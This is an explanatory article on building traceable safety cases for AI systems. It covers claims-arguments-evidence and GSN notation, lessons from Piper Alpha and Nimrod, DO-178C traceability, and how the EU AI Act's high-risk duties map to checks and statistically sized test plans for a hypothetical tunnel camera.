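# Turning AI governance requirements into traceable safety cases that stay up to date

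## Safety cases, governance duties and the gap between them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Some writers call this an assurance case. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment, usually before a major decision such as whether to put the system into service. A regulator or an independent reviewer then looks for faults in the argument. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have taken up the method for artificial intelligence (AI), including frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

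AI laws, codes and company policies use much more general terms, such as "appropriate robustness" or "acceptable risk". There is some reason for this, since one text may have to cover both a tumour detector and a chatbot. But engineers can't test whether a system is "appropriate" until someone defines the word for that system. Someone also has to break the definition into statements that a test could show to be false, and record which version of the system was tested. Because AI systems change often, someone then has to notice when a statement is no longer true.

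*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a maximum yearly risk. The arguments give reasons to think the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports those reasons, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise.

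A safety case needs claims, evidence and argument steps. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis, log or review that supports a claim. An argument step is the stated reason why certain evidence or lower-level claims are enough to support a higher-level claim.

### One example in two notations

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, using one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it.

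In a hypothetical example, a factory yard has a motorised gate, and a camera and a neural network stop the gate when a person stands in its path. Five elements of the gate's safety case are enough to show both notations.

| Content of the element | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is acceptably safe for people walking through it in daylight | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| The gate can strike a walker only if the camera misses the person or the gate fails to stop | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
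| The camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 people in daylight | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| The gate stops within half a second of the camera's signal | Claim | Goal, with a hollow diamond below it |
| Report of 300 daylight crossings without a miss | Evidence | Solution (circle) |

In GSN, the hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has yet argued for. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it. Hollow-headed arrows link a goal to its context, here "daylight, people on foot". A GSN author can put that context in a separate box, while a CAE author writes it into the claim. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) rules out loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself. It also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not prove it true.

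Practitioners disagree about how much of its reasoning a safety case must state. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for frontier AI in which a claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument between them. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument as optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well, so the template does not break the notation's rules. The criticism still holds, because the link between a test score and a novel cyberattack is not well understood.

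How much is the report of 300 crossings worth? Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that evidence has to do more than agree with a claim: it must separate the claim from its opposite. They recommend comparing the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false, and one measure they discuss is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

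The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If the camera missed 1 person in 100, and the crossings were independent, the chance of 300 crossings without a miss would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If it missed 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. For these two cases, the measure is roughly 0.9, so 300 crossings without a miss are good evidence for the claim.

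Now suppose the crossings tested last year's network and the supplier has since retrained it. Unless someone can show what the old network's behaviour tells us about the new one's, the clean run is about as likely whether the new network is good or bad, so the measure falls to about zero even though the report is unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point with a test procedure that engineers had validated only on a previous version of a system. They would usually have assessors use "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, but the comparison is the same.

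The argument step needs similar care because it works only if the camera and the stopping mechanism are the only two things that can go wrong. A gate that restarts by itself after a power cut would be a third. Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to state "there are no other ways" as a separate claim, supported by a hazard analysis, so that the lower claims imply the higher one rather than merely suggest it.

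A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a claim or an argument step. An undercutting defeater attacks the support for a claim. For example, all 300 walkers may have worn high-visibility vests, which would make the test weak evidence about visitors in grey coats. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a logged incident in which the camera missed a visitor. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team should gather evidence until it can either refute the doubt and set it aside, or sustain it. If the doubt is sustained, the team must change the argument or the system, and may have to take a deployed system offline. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each doubt, with fields for the claim it affects, the event that would bring it about, how the team monitors it and the remaining risk.

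### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases became famous after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation to the regulator, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. As a result of the inquiry, operators had to explain why their own platforms were safe instead of pointing to the rules they had followed.

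About a decade later, Cullen led another inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and heard that railway safety cases had become bureaucratic documents. A former inspector of railways told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The charge gained acceptance after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work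 to the manufacturer, and that hardly anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Forty per cent of the risks in it were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that killed the crew.

In the gate example, the equivalent would be approving the top claim while the hollow diamond still hangs beneath the claim about stopping. The diagram shows the gap, but someone has to check it and have the authority to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and listed a dozen shortcomings. Several concern upkeep more than writing, such as cases that described an aircraft as designed and ignored its age, and cases that sat on a shelf once finished. He still described safety cases as invaluable. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming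 safety, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed the idea and rejected it.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence, though most practitioners think safety cases work. Nimrod is a single well-documented failure and doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a safety case can have the right form, cost a great deal and still be wrong about the main hazard.

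### Traceability, and why a trained model breaks it

A reader can challenge a claim only if they can get from it to the engineering records that support it. Traceability means recorded links that let a reader go from a duty to the engineering artefacts that meet it, and back. An engineering artefact is a versioned product of development, such as a requirement, dataset, model file, test report or monitoring log.

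Aviation has the strictest working example of traceability. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software, and its demands increase with the harm a failure could cause, from Level E (no safety effect) to Level A (catastrophe). For example, software might be required to warn the crew when cabin pressure falls below a set limit. At Level A, developers refine that requirement into high-level and then low-level software requirements. Programmers write the code that compares the sensor reading with the limit, and testers feed in a reading just below it. At each stage, someone records how the work links to the previous stage.

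Following the links downward reveals missing work, such as a requirement with no code or no test, and following them upward reveals code that no requirement called for. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) notes that assessors count such orphan code as a finding against the developer even when it works correctly. This strictness makes sense because nobody has considered what the code might do in flight. NASA's guidance to its software engineers also describes using the links to work out which designs, code and tests are affected when a requirement changes.

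A neural network breaks the traceability chain in the middle. Its program code is a short routine of multiplications and additions that could run a network that recognises runways or one that recognises cats. What the network does depends on its weights, often millions of numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted using example data. A requirement such as "detect a person in a grey coat" therefore can't be traced to any line of code or identifiable group of weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that developers cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for such a model.

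Test coverage fails as a safeguard too. Testers of ordinary software measure which lines and branches their tests have run, because a branch that hasn't been run may hide unintended behaviour. In a neural network, nearly every input runs all the code, so a single arbitrary test can reach 100 per cent coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

The root cause of the break in traceability is that people cannot work out a network's function from its weights. Zietsman attributes the break to AI systems being non-deterministic, that is, liable to give different outputs for the same input. Many chatbots are non-deterministic, but a network with fixed weights in an aircraft can respond identically to the same image every time and still be untraceable.

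Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet the standard at Level D, the lowest level of software that can affect safety. They treat the trained network as if it were a set of low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at Level D. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed a certification route for one such system, a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the agreement in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They also report that the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, will not at first accept machine learning in components at the two most critical levels. The Level D solution does not extend to higher levels, where the standard requires more.

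For machine learning, EASA instead asks developers to trace where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled it, and which training run produced which version of the model. An investigator can then find the likely source of a fault, and an auditor can confirm that the delivered model is the one the developer tested. These records cannot show that the model meets a requirement, so the developer also needs statistical tests and an argument for why those tests are enough. That argument, which others can dispute, replaces the link from requirement to code that programmers had in conventional software. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) still described a mismatch between machine learning and the aviation standards, and cited a literature review in which no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality.

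Language models pose difficulties that an altitude adviser does not. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, so the list of hazards is never quite complete. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against. A supplier may also update its model without notice, leaving a company that builds on it with evidence about a system the company no longer runs.

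### A checklist, a legal argument and a safety argument

The supplier of the factory gate might keep three files: a completed checklist, an argument that the gate meets the law, and an argument that it is safe. People easily confuse them because all three draw on the same test reports. Suppose the law requires suppliers to achieve accuracy appropriate to the gate's declared use, to test it, and to keep operating logs for six months.

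- The checklist can be complete while the legal argument fails. "Accuracy tested" gets an honest tick even if the camera missed one person in five, which nobody would call appropriate.
- The legal argument can hold while the gate is dangerous. The supplier declares the gate for daylight use and tests it thoroughly in daylight, and then the customer starts a night shift.
- A gate can be safe and unlawful. Its edge might be so soft and its motor so weak that it could not injure anyone even with the camera switched off, but the supplier deletes the logs after a month.

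Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that using good test methods or conforming to a design standard is not an outcome. They apply the same rule to the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. A developer cannot make a safety case just by showing that it followed its framework. It must also argue that following the framework keeps risk acceptable, including why the framework's thresholds are set where they are.

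The aviation software industry has long worked with this distinction but has rarely stated it. Compliance with DO-178C and its predecessor had been the main route to approval for about two decades when Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, set out to uncover the standard's implicit safety case, meaning the reasons to believe that software developed to the standard is fit to fly. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, acknowledge aviation software's good safety record but say that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what working would mean. The record is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but it cannot show how much the standard contributed, and it is even weaker evidence about a new kind of software.

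Some legal duties, such as keeping logs, may never support a claim that the system is safe today, though they help investigators later. A duty of accuracy can be relevant to both the legal argument and the safety argument, with a different pass threshold in each. A supplier who files everything under "compliance" will find it hard to tell which conclusion a failed test undermines.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

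Even a supplier that keeps the files separate has to turn the wording of a duty into something testable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three uncertainties in this step.

Interpretive uncertainty is uncertainty about what the duty means. A duty to make the gate appropriately robust leaves unclear whether the camera must cope with heavy rain, or with a teenager who holds up a cardboard box to fool it. The limit of 1 missed person in 100 in the gate's safety case was arbitrary, and a regulator could fairly call it too lax. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative sketch of what a settled answer might look like. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least 1 in 10 million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths, but do not defend the number. Nobody has yet worked out how to specify the top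 claim for frontier models, as researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute admit in their list of open problems. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues add in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that full and correct safety cases cannot yet be written.

Operational uncertainty is about how to carry out the duty. Once the supplier has decided that the camera must work in rain, it can wait for wet days, spray the yard with a hose or add simulated rain to old video, and the three tests may give different results. Buscemi and colleagues address this by breaking each duty into sub-requirements and attaching checks to each. Under robustness, for example, they list stress testing, detection of drift in the incoming data and deliberate fault injection. An assessor can see from these checks what to look for, but most have no pass mark, and the paper leaves room for other ways of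 dividing the duties. It therefore reduces operational uncertainty more than interpretive uncertainty.

Procedural uncertainty concerns which procedure or standard applies, and who decides. In the EU, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. A supplier may have to find out whether it can assess its own product or needs a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by an EU state to carry out the assessment. Buscemi and colleagues report that standards are still in draft and that notified bodies are being appointed gradually. Similarly, in aviation, EASA prefers to publish general guidance before it approves applications, while the FAA settles novel questions project by project, so the maker of one small network may have to prepare two sets of arguments.

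More effort in one area does not make up for neglect in another. A supplier can run ten thousand rain tests without learning how many misses the law allows. A clear ruling from a regulator could settle that limit, but not whether tests done with a hose reflect performance in a real storm.

### From duty to update trigger

The full translation has eight links. Here they are for the gate, starting from a duty of robustness.

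| Link | What it holds for the gate |
|---|---|
| Duty | "Appropriate robustness" |
| Sub-requirement | The camera detects people on foot in the weather the yard normally gets |
| Claim | The camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 people in daylight rain |
| Argument step | A clean run of 300 independent crossings would be unlikely if the camera missed 1 in 100 or more, and the test conditions match the yard's |
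| Evidence | Results of 300 crossings in rain |
| Versioned artefact | Network file 2.3, test video set 5 and the signed report that names both |
| Monitor | Weekly count of people whom the camera missed and a pressure sensor on the gate's edge caught |
| Update trigger | A retrained network, a new camera, a count above the agreed limit, or twelve months since the last review |

Lawyers and policy staff are mostly responsible for the upper links, safety engineers for the middle ones, and whoever builds and runs the system for the lower ones. An update trigger is an event or date that requires the owner to re-examine the safety case. Some of these events come from the monitor. Engineers call a monitor a safety performance indicator if it has a threshold that shows when a claim has become false.

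Suppose the supplier retrains the network and issues file 2.4. An engineer starts at the versioned artefact, finds that the rain report covers file 2.3, and follows the links up to the claim and the duty that rested on it. Until someone repeats the test or shows why the old result carries over, the claim has no support. Aviation has a comparable rule for software tools used in certification. As Zietsman summarises DO-330, the standard for these tools, a developer may reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting without qualifying it again. If the setting has changed, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, the developer must requalify it, using an impact analysis to determine how much of the earlier work still applies.

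## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems turned into checks

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from the practices it bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under an EU law listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

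In their paper *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024) describe Articles 9 to 15 as high-level requirements without concrete guidelines for compliance. Those seven articles, together with Articles 17 and 72, make up nine duties.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, reduce and test for risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" |
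| 10, data | Use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria, such as being representative |
| 11, technical documentation | Write a file before sale that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13, transparency | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
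| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate level" of all three and keep it throughout the system's life |
| 17, quality management | Run documented procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Monitor the system after sale, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation |

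Articles 9 and 15 come closest to setting a level of performance, but neither contains a figure. In the European Commission's online edition of the legal text, *Article 9* requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and *Article 15* requires it to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The provider therefore has to choose the number itself before testing.

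### New dates and unfinished standards

Providers were originally due to meet most of these duties from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU postponed them by publishing the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through Annex I. The legislators blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for the delay.

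The delay covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 but not Article 72, which is in a later chapter and so has formally applied since August 2026. In practice, Article 72 has little to apply to yet, because the delay also covers Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

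Systems already on the market are also exempt until the provider makes a significant change to their design, and the exemption covers identical new units of an old model. After such a change, every duty applies, including conformity assessment. This makes a significant design change a legal update trigger, but it also lets providers postpone the cost of compliance by leaving an old model unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

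Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to spell out much of what the duties mean in practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers.

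So far one standard is known to have completed this route. EN 18286, on quality management, became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, about three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It gives providers a clearer route to compliance with Article 17, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in announcing that it "changes everything". The standard covers how a company organises its work and is not specific to any sector, so it does not set limits such as how many people a camera may miss.

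Other standards were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft for Article 9, went out to national members for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The logging draft was due to reach the comment stage in February 2025 but reached it in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, which lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If the Commission again needs three months, providers of Annex III systems will have about three months left to apply the logging standard.

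In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to save time by skipping the final vote on any draft that passes the comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will address the remaining comments in the next version, which they will start work on as soon as the first is published. A safety case that relies on one of these standards should therefore name the edition and be updated when a new one comes out.

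### Sixty-six checks from eleven requirements

Buscemi and colleagues published their mapping in December 2025, before any of these standards were final. It derives individual checks from the Act in four steps.

1. They group the Act's duties under eleven requirements. Seven come from ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group issued in 2019: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines are not law, and the mapping uses them only as headings. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.
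2. They divide these into 48 sub-requirements. The Act states some of them outright, and the authors consider that the rest can reasonably be derived from it.
3. They find a source that explains how to meet or assess each sub-requirement. Most are international standards, the EU's data protection law, or an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors. Where these lacked technical detail, the authors turned to research papers.
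4. They attach 66 methods of checking and sort them by type and target. A control examines procedures, safeguards and documents, while a test measures how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

This gives seven checks for Article 15. The check on fault injection, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see whether it keeps working, comes from Basiri and colleagues (2016). The check on attacks draws partly on Brundage and colleagues (2020).

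| Sub-requirement | Method | Source | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing | ISACA manual | Test | Processes |
| | Detecting drift in the data | ISACA manual | Test | Data, processes |
| | Fault injection | Basiri and colleagues | Test | Processes |
| | Back-up components | ISACA manual | Control | Processes, final product |
| Robustness to attacks | Red teaming (simulated attacks) | Brundage and colleagues, ISACA manual | Test | Processes, final product |
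| Fallback | Handover to a human | 2019 ethics guidelines | Control | Processes, final product |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Comparing the model's confidence with its actual performance | ISACA manual | Test | Model |

Of the 66 methods, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, partly because many of the Act's duties concern documents and procedures. Even a test can be a question about paperwork. For stress testing, the assessor has to establish whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases", and a system that failed the test would still satisfy that wording. The target column lists stress testing under processes, not under the model, which fits this reading.

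The mapping also misses some of the Act's few specific requirements. None of the seven checks covers the duty to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, and none of the nine risk-management checks covers the duty to fix thresholds before testing, which is the part of Article 9 that would force a provider to commit to a number. Buscemi and colleagues also left out sector safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars and ISO 14971 for medical devices, because these play no part in deciding whether a system is high-risk under the Act. That is reasonable for classification, but sector standards are often the first place for an engineer to look for a pass mark.

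### The intrusion detector at Scania

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a real system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects suspicious messages on a vehicle's internal network. The vehicle's electronic units communicate over this network, and an attacker who gets into it may be able to interfere with safety functions. The detector uses machine learning and logical rules, and shows engineers why it raised an alarm. The project is still running, and the published table covers only part of the mapping.

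Six of the seven Article 15 checks appear in the table. Two entries report finished tests, in which the team ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with synthetic data, including forged clock-synchronisation messages. Two describe features of the detector, such as sending low-confidence alerts to a human. The last two are instructions to monitor the network traffic for drift and to make sure the detector can fall back on simpler rules. The table doesn't give a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a pass mark.

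The case study shows that engineers can fill in the mapping for a real product, and that doing so separates finished work from plans. It cannot show that the detector is robust. It also does not test the main benefit the authors expect, that different organisations will assess systems in comparable ways. Testing that would require two teams to assess the same system independently and compare their answers.

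The numbering also differs between the mapping and the Scania table. In the mapping, M4.4 is the check on datasheets (descriptions of where a dataset came from and what it contains), and M4.5 is a rule about telling users that they are dealing with an AI. In the Scania table, M4.4 is the check on model documentation, and M4.5 is the check on datasheets. This is a small error in a paper, but in a working safety case it would attach evidence to the wrong duty.

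The paper classifies the detector as high-risk under both annexes. But vehicle safety laws are in Section B of Annex I, and Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to systems that are high-risk through that section. The content of those articles is meant to be applied through vehicle law.

### An earlier method based on supplier contracts

The Scania table does not show which company owes which evidence to which other company. Kelly, Zafar and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, had started from that problem in *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). They wrote in March 2024 and worked from the provisional agreement of December 2023, so their method predates both the final Act and the Omnibus.

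Their method first translates each article into quality attributes, properties engineers already use to describe products. Most come from ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems. The authors added others that the Act calls for, including human oversight. Article 15, for example, becomes functional correctness, fault tolerance, robustness, resistance and several more.

Each company in the supply chain then writes a design contract for each attribute. The contract lists the company's guarantees and the assumptions they depend on. One company's assumptions become technical requirements for others. In the worked example, a supplier of traffic-sign recognition for cars has to make its system explainable. It passes one requirement to the firm that integrates the parts and four to the developer of the AI model, including one to document the training data and settings.

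When something changes, such as the developer retraining the model, the supplier can use this structure to see which assumptions have lost their support and which guarantees depended on them. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, also encourages this approach by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs. Breaches can now lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

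Two months later, Heidemann and colleagues, from the same institute, drew such contracts as arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the company's component has the required quality, the guarantees are the goals below it, and evidence supports each one. Unlike a table of checks, the diagram at least has a place to explain why the evidence is enough.

The contracts often give little detail. In Kelly and colleagues' example of a brain-computer interface, the contract assumes that the classifier "reaches the desired level of accuracy and robustness on training data". It doesn't specify that level, and results on training data are a poor guide to how the classifier will behave on new data. In the traffic-sign example, the supplier guarantees "appropriate documentation", which repeats the Act's vague word "appropriate" without defining it. Kelly and colleagues concede that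 the lack of precise metrics is especially troublesome in contracts, and that they do not measure how fully their mapping covers each article.

### Article 15 worked down to a test report

One example is a hypothetical camera system that closes a road tunnel when someone walks onto the carriageway. Article 15 will apply to this system from December 2027, because Annex III lists safety components in the management of road traffic. The factory gate is no longer a suitable example because a motorised gate is machinery, which the Omnibus removed from the Act's direct scope.

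Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", both inside the system and in its surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. For the tunnel, the provider lists exhaust haze, headlight glare, a dirty lens and dropped video frames as possible disruptions. Deliberate attacks need a separate claim because an attacker looks for a disguise that works, and the miss rate measured on ordinary walkers does not limit how often that disguise succeeds.

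**Claim.** Version 4.1 of the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 people who walk onto the carriageway in the tunnel's normal conditions. The provider has to defend this figure under Article 9. If about 20 people a year walk into the tunnel, a miss rate of 1 in 100 would mean the detector misses about one person every five years, with staff watching the control-room screens as a backup. Someone has to judge whether that is acceptable, and the safety case should record who did and why.

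**Test plan.** On nights when the tunnel is closed, volunteers walk out from a lay-by one at a time. The testers draw the clothing and conditions at random, in proportion to how often each occurs. An alarm within two seconds is a success and anything else is a miss. The testers fix the number of trials in advance.

If a detector misses a proportion *p* of people, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The provider wants a test that a detector with a miss rate of 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

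0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

The answer is 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495 while 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 0.05. The gate example rounded this up to 300 crossings. Engineers would say that 299 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1% "at 95% confidence". This means that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in twenty, not that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

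A detector that misses 1 person in 200 satisfies the claim but has only about a 22% chance of passing the test. A provider that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs a detector far better than the claim requires, and even one that misses 1 in 1,000 fails about a quarter of the time. Stricter claims need many more trials, and showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A plan that allows one miss needs 473 trials. The provider must choose between the two plans in advance. If it runs 299 trials, sees one miss and then extends the test to 473, a detector that misses 1 in 100 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. This is a practical reason for Article 9's rule that thresholds be set before testing.

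The calculation also depends on the conditions of the test.

- The trials must be independent. Suppose 30 volunteers each walk out ten times. If detection depends mainly on a person's height and clothing, those 300 trials contain little more information than 30, and a clean run of 30 supports only a miss rate below about 9.5%.
- The mix of conditions must match the tunnel's. If a tenth of the trials take place in haze, only about 30 of them test haze, so the limit for haze alone is again about 9.5%. A separate 1% claim for each of four conditions would take 1,196 trials.
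- The people must resemble those who really turn up. Volunteers who walk upright provide no evidence about an injured driver crawling away from a crash.
- The system must stay the same. Every trial has to use version 4.1 with the camera and settings that the tunnel will have.

The versioned report identifies the exact software file, the camera model and its settings, and the test plan's version and approval date. It lists every trial with its conditions and result, including any that the testers discarded and why. The instructions for use then declare the miss rate that the report supports, "below 1% in the conditions tested", rather than the zero misses observed in the trials.

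The monitoring plan under Article 72 can use the same arithmetic. If 20 people walk into the tunnel in a year and the claim is true, the chance of two or more misses that year is below 2%. The provider could therefore re-examine the claim after two misses in a year. Staff have to review the recordings to count misses, since the detector cannot log people it fails to detect.

### Coverage without a pass mark

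An assessor could have got some of this from a table of checks. It would have listed stress tests, drift detection and a human fallback, so a provider that had forgotten one of them would have found out. Assessors in two countries could also have used it to compare the tunnel with a rival product, line by line. Buscemi and colleagues worry that organisations and member states will turn identical duties into very different checks, and a shared list reduces that risk.

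Filling in the table would not have produced the figure of 1 in 100, the reason for it, or the warning about 30 volunteers. Other lists have the same gap. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a set of checks from another institute, has a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The tunnel's provider could truthfully answer yes after 20 trials in clear air and 5 in haze.

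Buscemi and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They call the mapping an intermediate layer between the legal text and the assessment, to be revised as guidance and standards arrive, and do not present it as a definitive interpretation of the law. They also expect regulators and industries to add their own metrics. This is a good answer on thresholds, because no single figure could suit both a tunnel camera and a program that sorts job applications.

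The paper is weaker on the missing argument. It says that conformity comes from combinations of controls and tests rather than isolated checks, but it does not explain which combination would be enough or how an assessor could tell. It also says that the mapping reduces interpretive uncertainty, but a provider who completes all 66 checks still does not know whether a regulator will accept 1 miss in 100.

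Providers could fix much of this now by adding two more columns, one for the threshold and its justification and one for why the evidence is enough. The cybersecurity draft may help, since it will include objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately meets a security objective, according to its catalogue entry at iTeh Standards. For robustness, Article 15 requires the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so a provider preparing for December 2027 will probably have to choose its own threshold and defend it.

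## A person detector in industrial machinery and in a car

The provider of the tunnel camera can assess its own product, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that may need a notified body. A similar camera on a factory floor may need an outside assessment. Suppose it watches the space around a robot arm, and a neural network stops the arm when a person comes near. From 20 January 2027, the main law for such equipment will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation.

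### Routes through a notified body

The amount of outside scrutiny depends on whether and where Annex I of the regulation lists the product. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. They also assess unlisted products themselves.

The camera could belong in either part. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", while Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains "self-evolving". It could mean any software that acquired its behaviour through training, or only software that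 keeps learning after installation. A camera whose network stays fixed after sale is in Part A on the first reading and in Part B on the second.

For now, the second reading may also require assessment by a notified body. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards under the regulation deal with AI yet. Without them, it is hard to see how a manufacturer could meet the condition for assessing the camera without a notified body.

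A manufacturer of a Part A product can choose among three routes.

| Route | What the notified body examines | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination, then production control (modules B and C) | A sample of the product and its documentation | Makes sure that later units match the sample |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | The company's quality management system | Designs and builds under that system |
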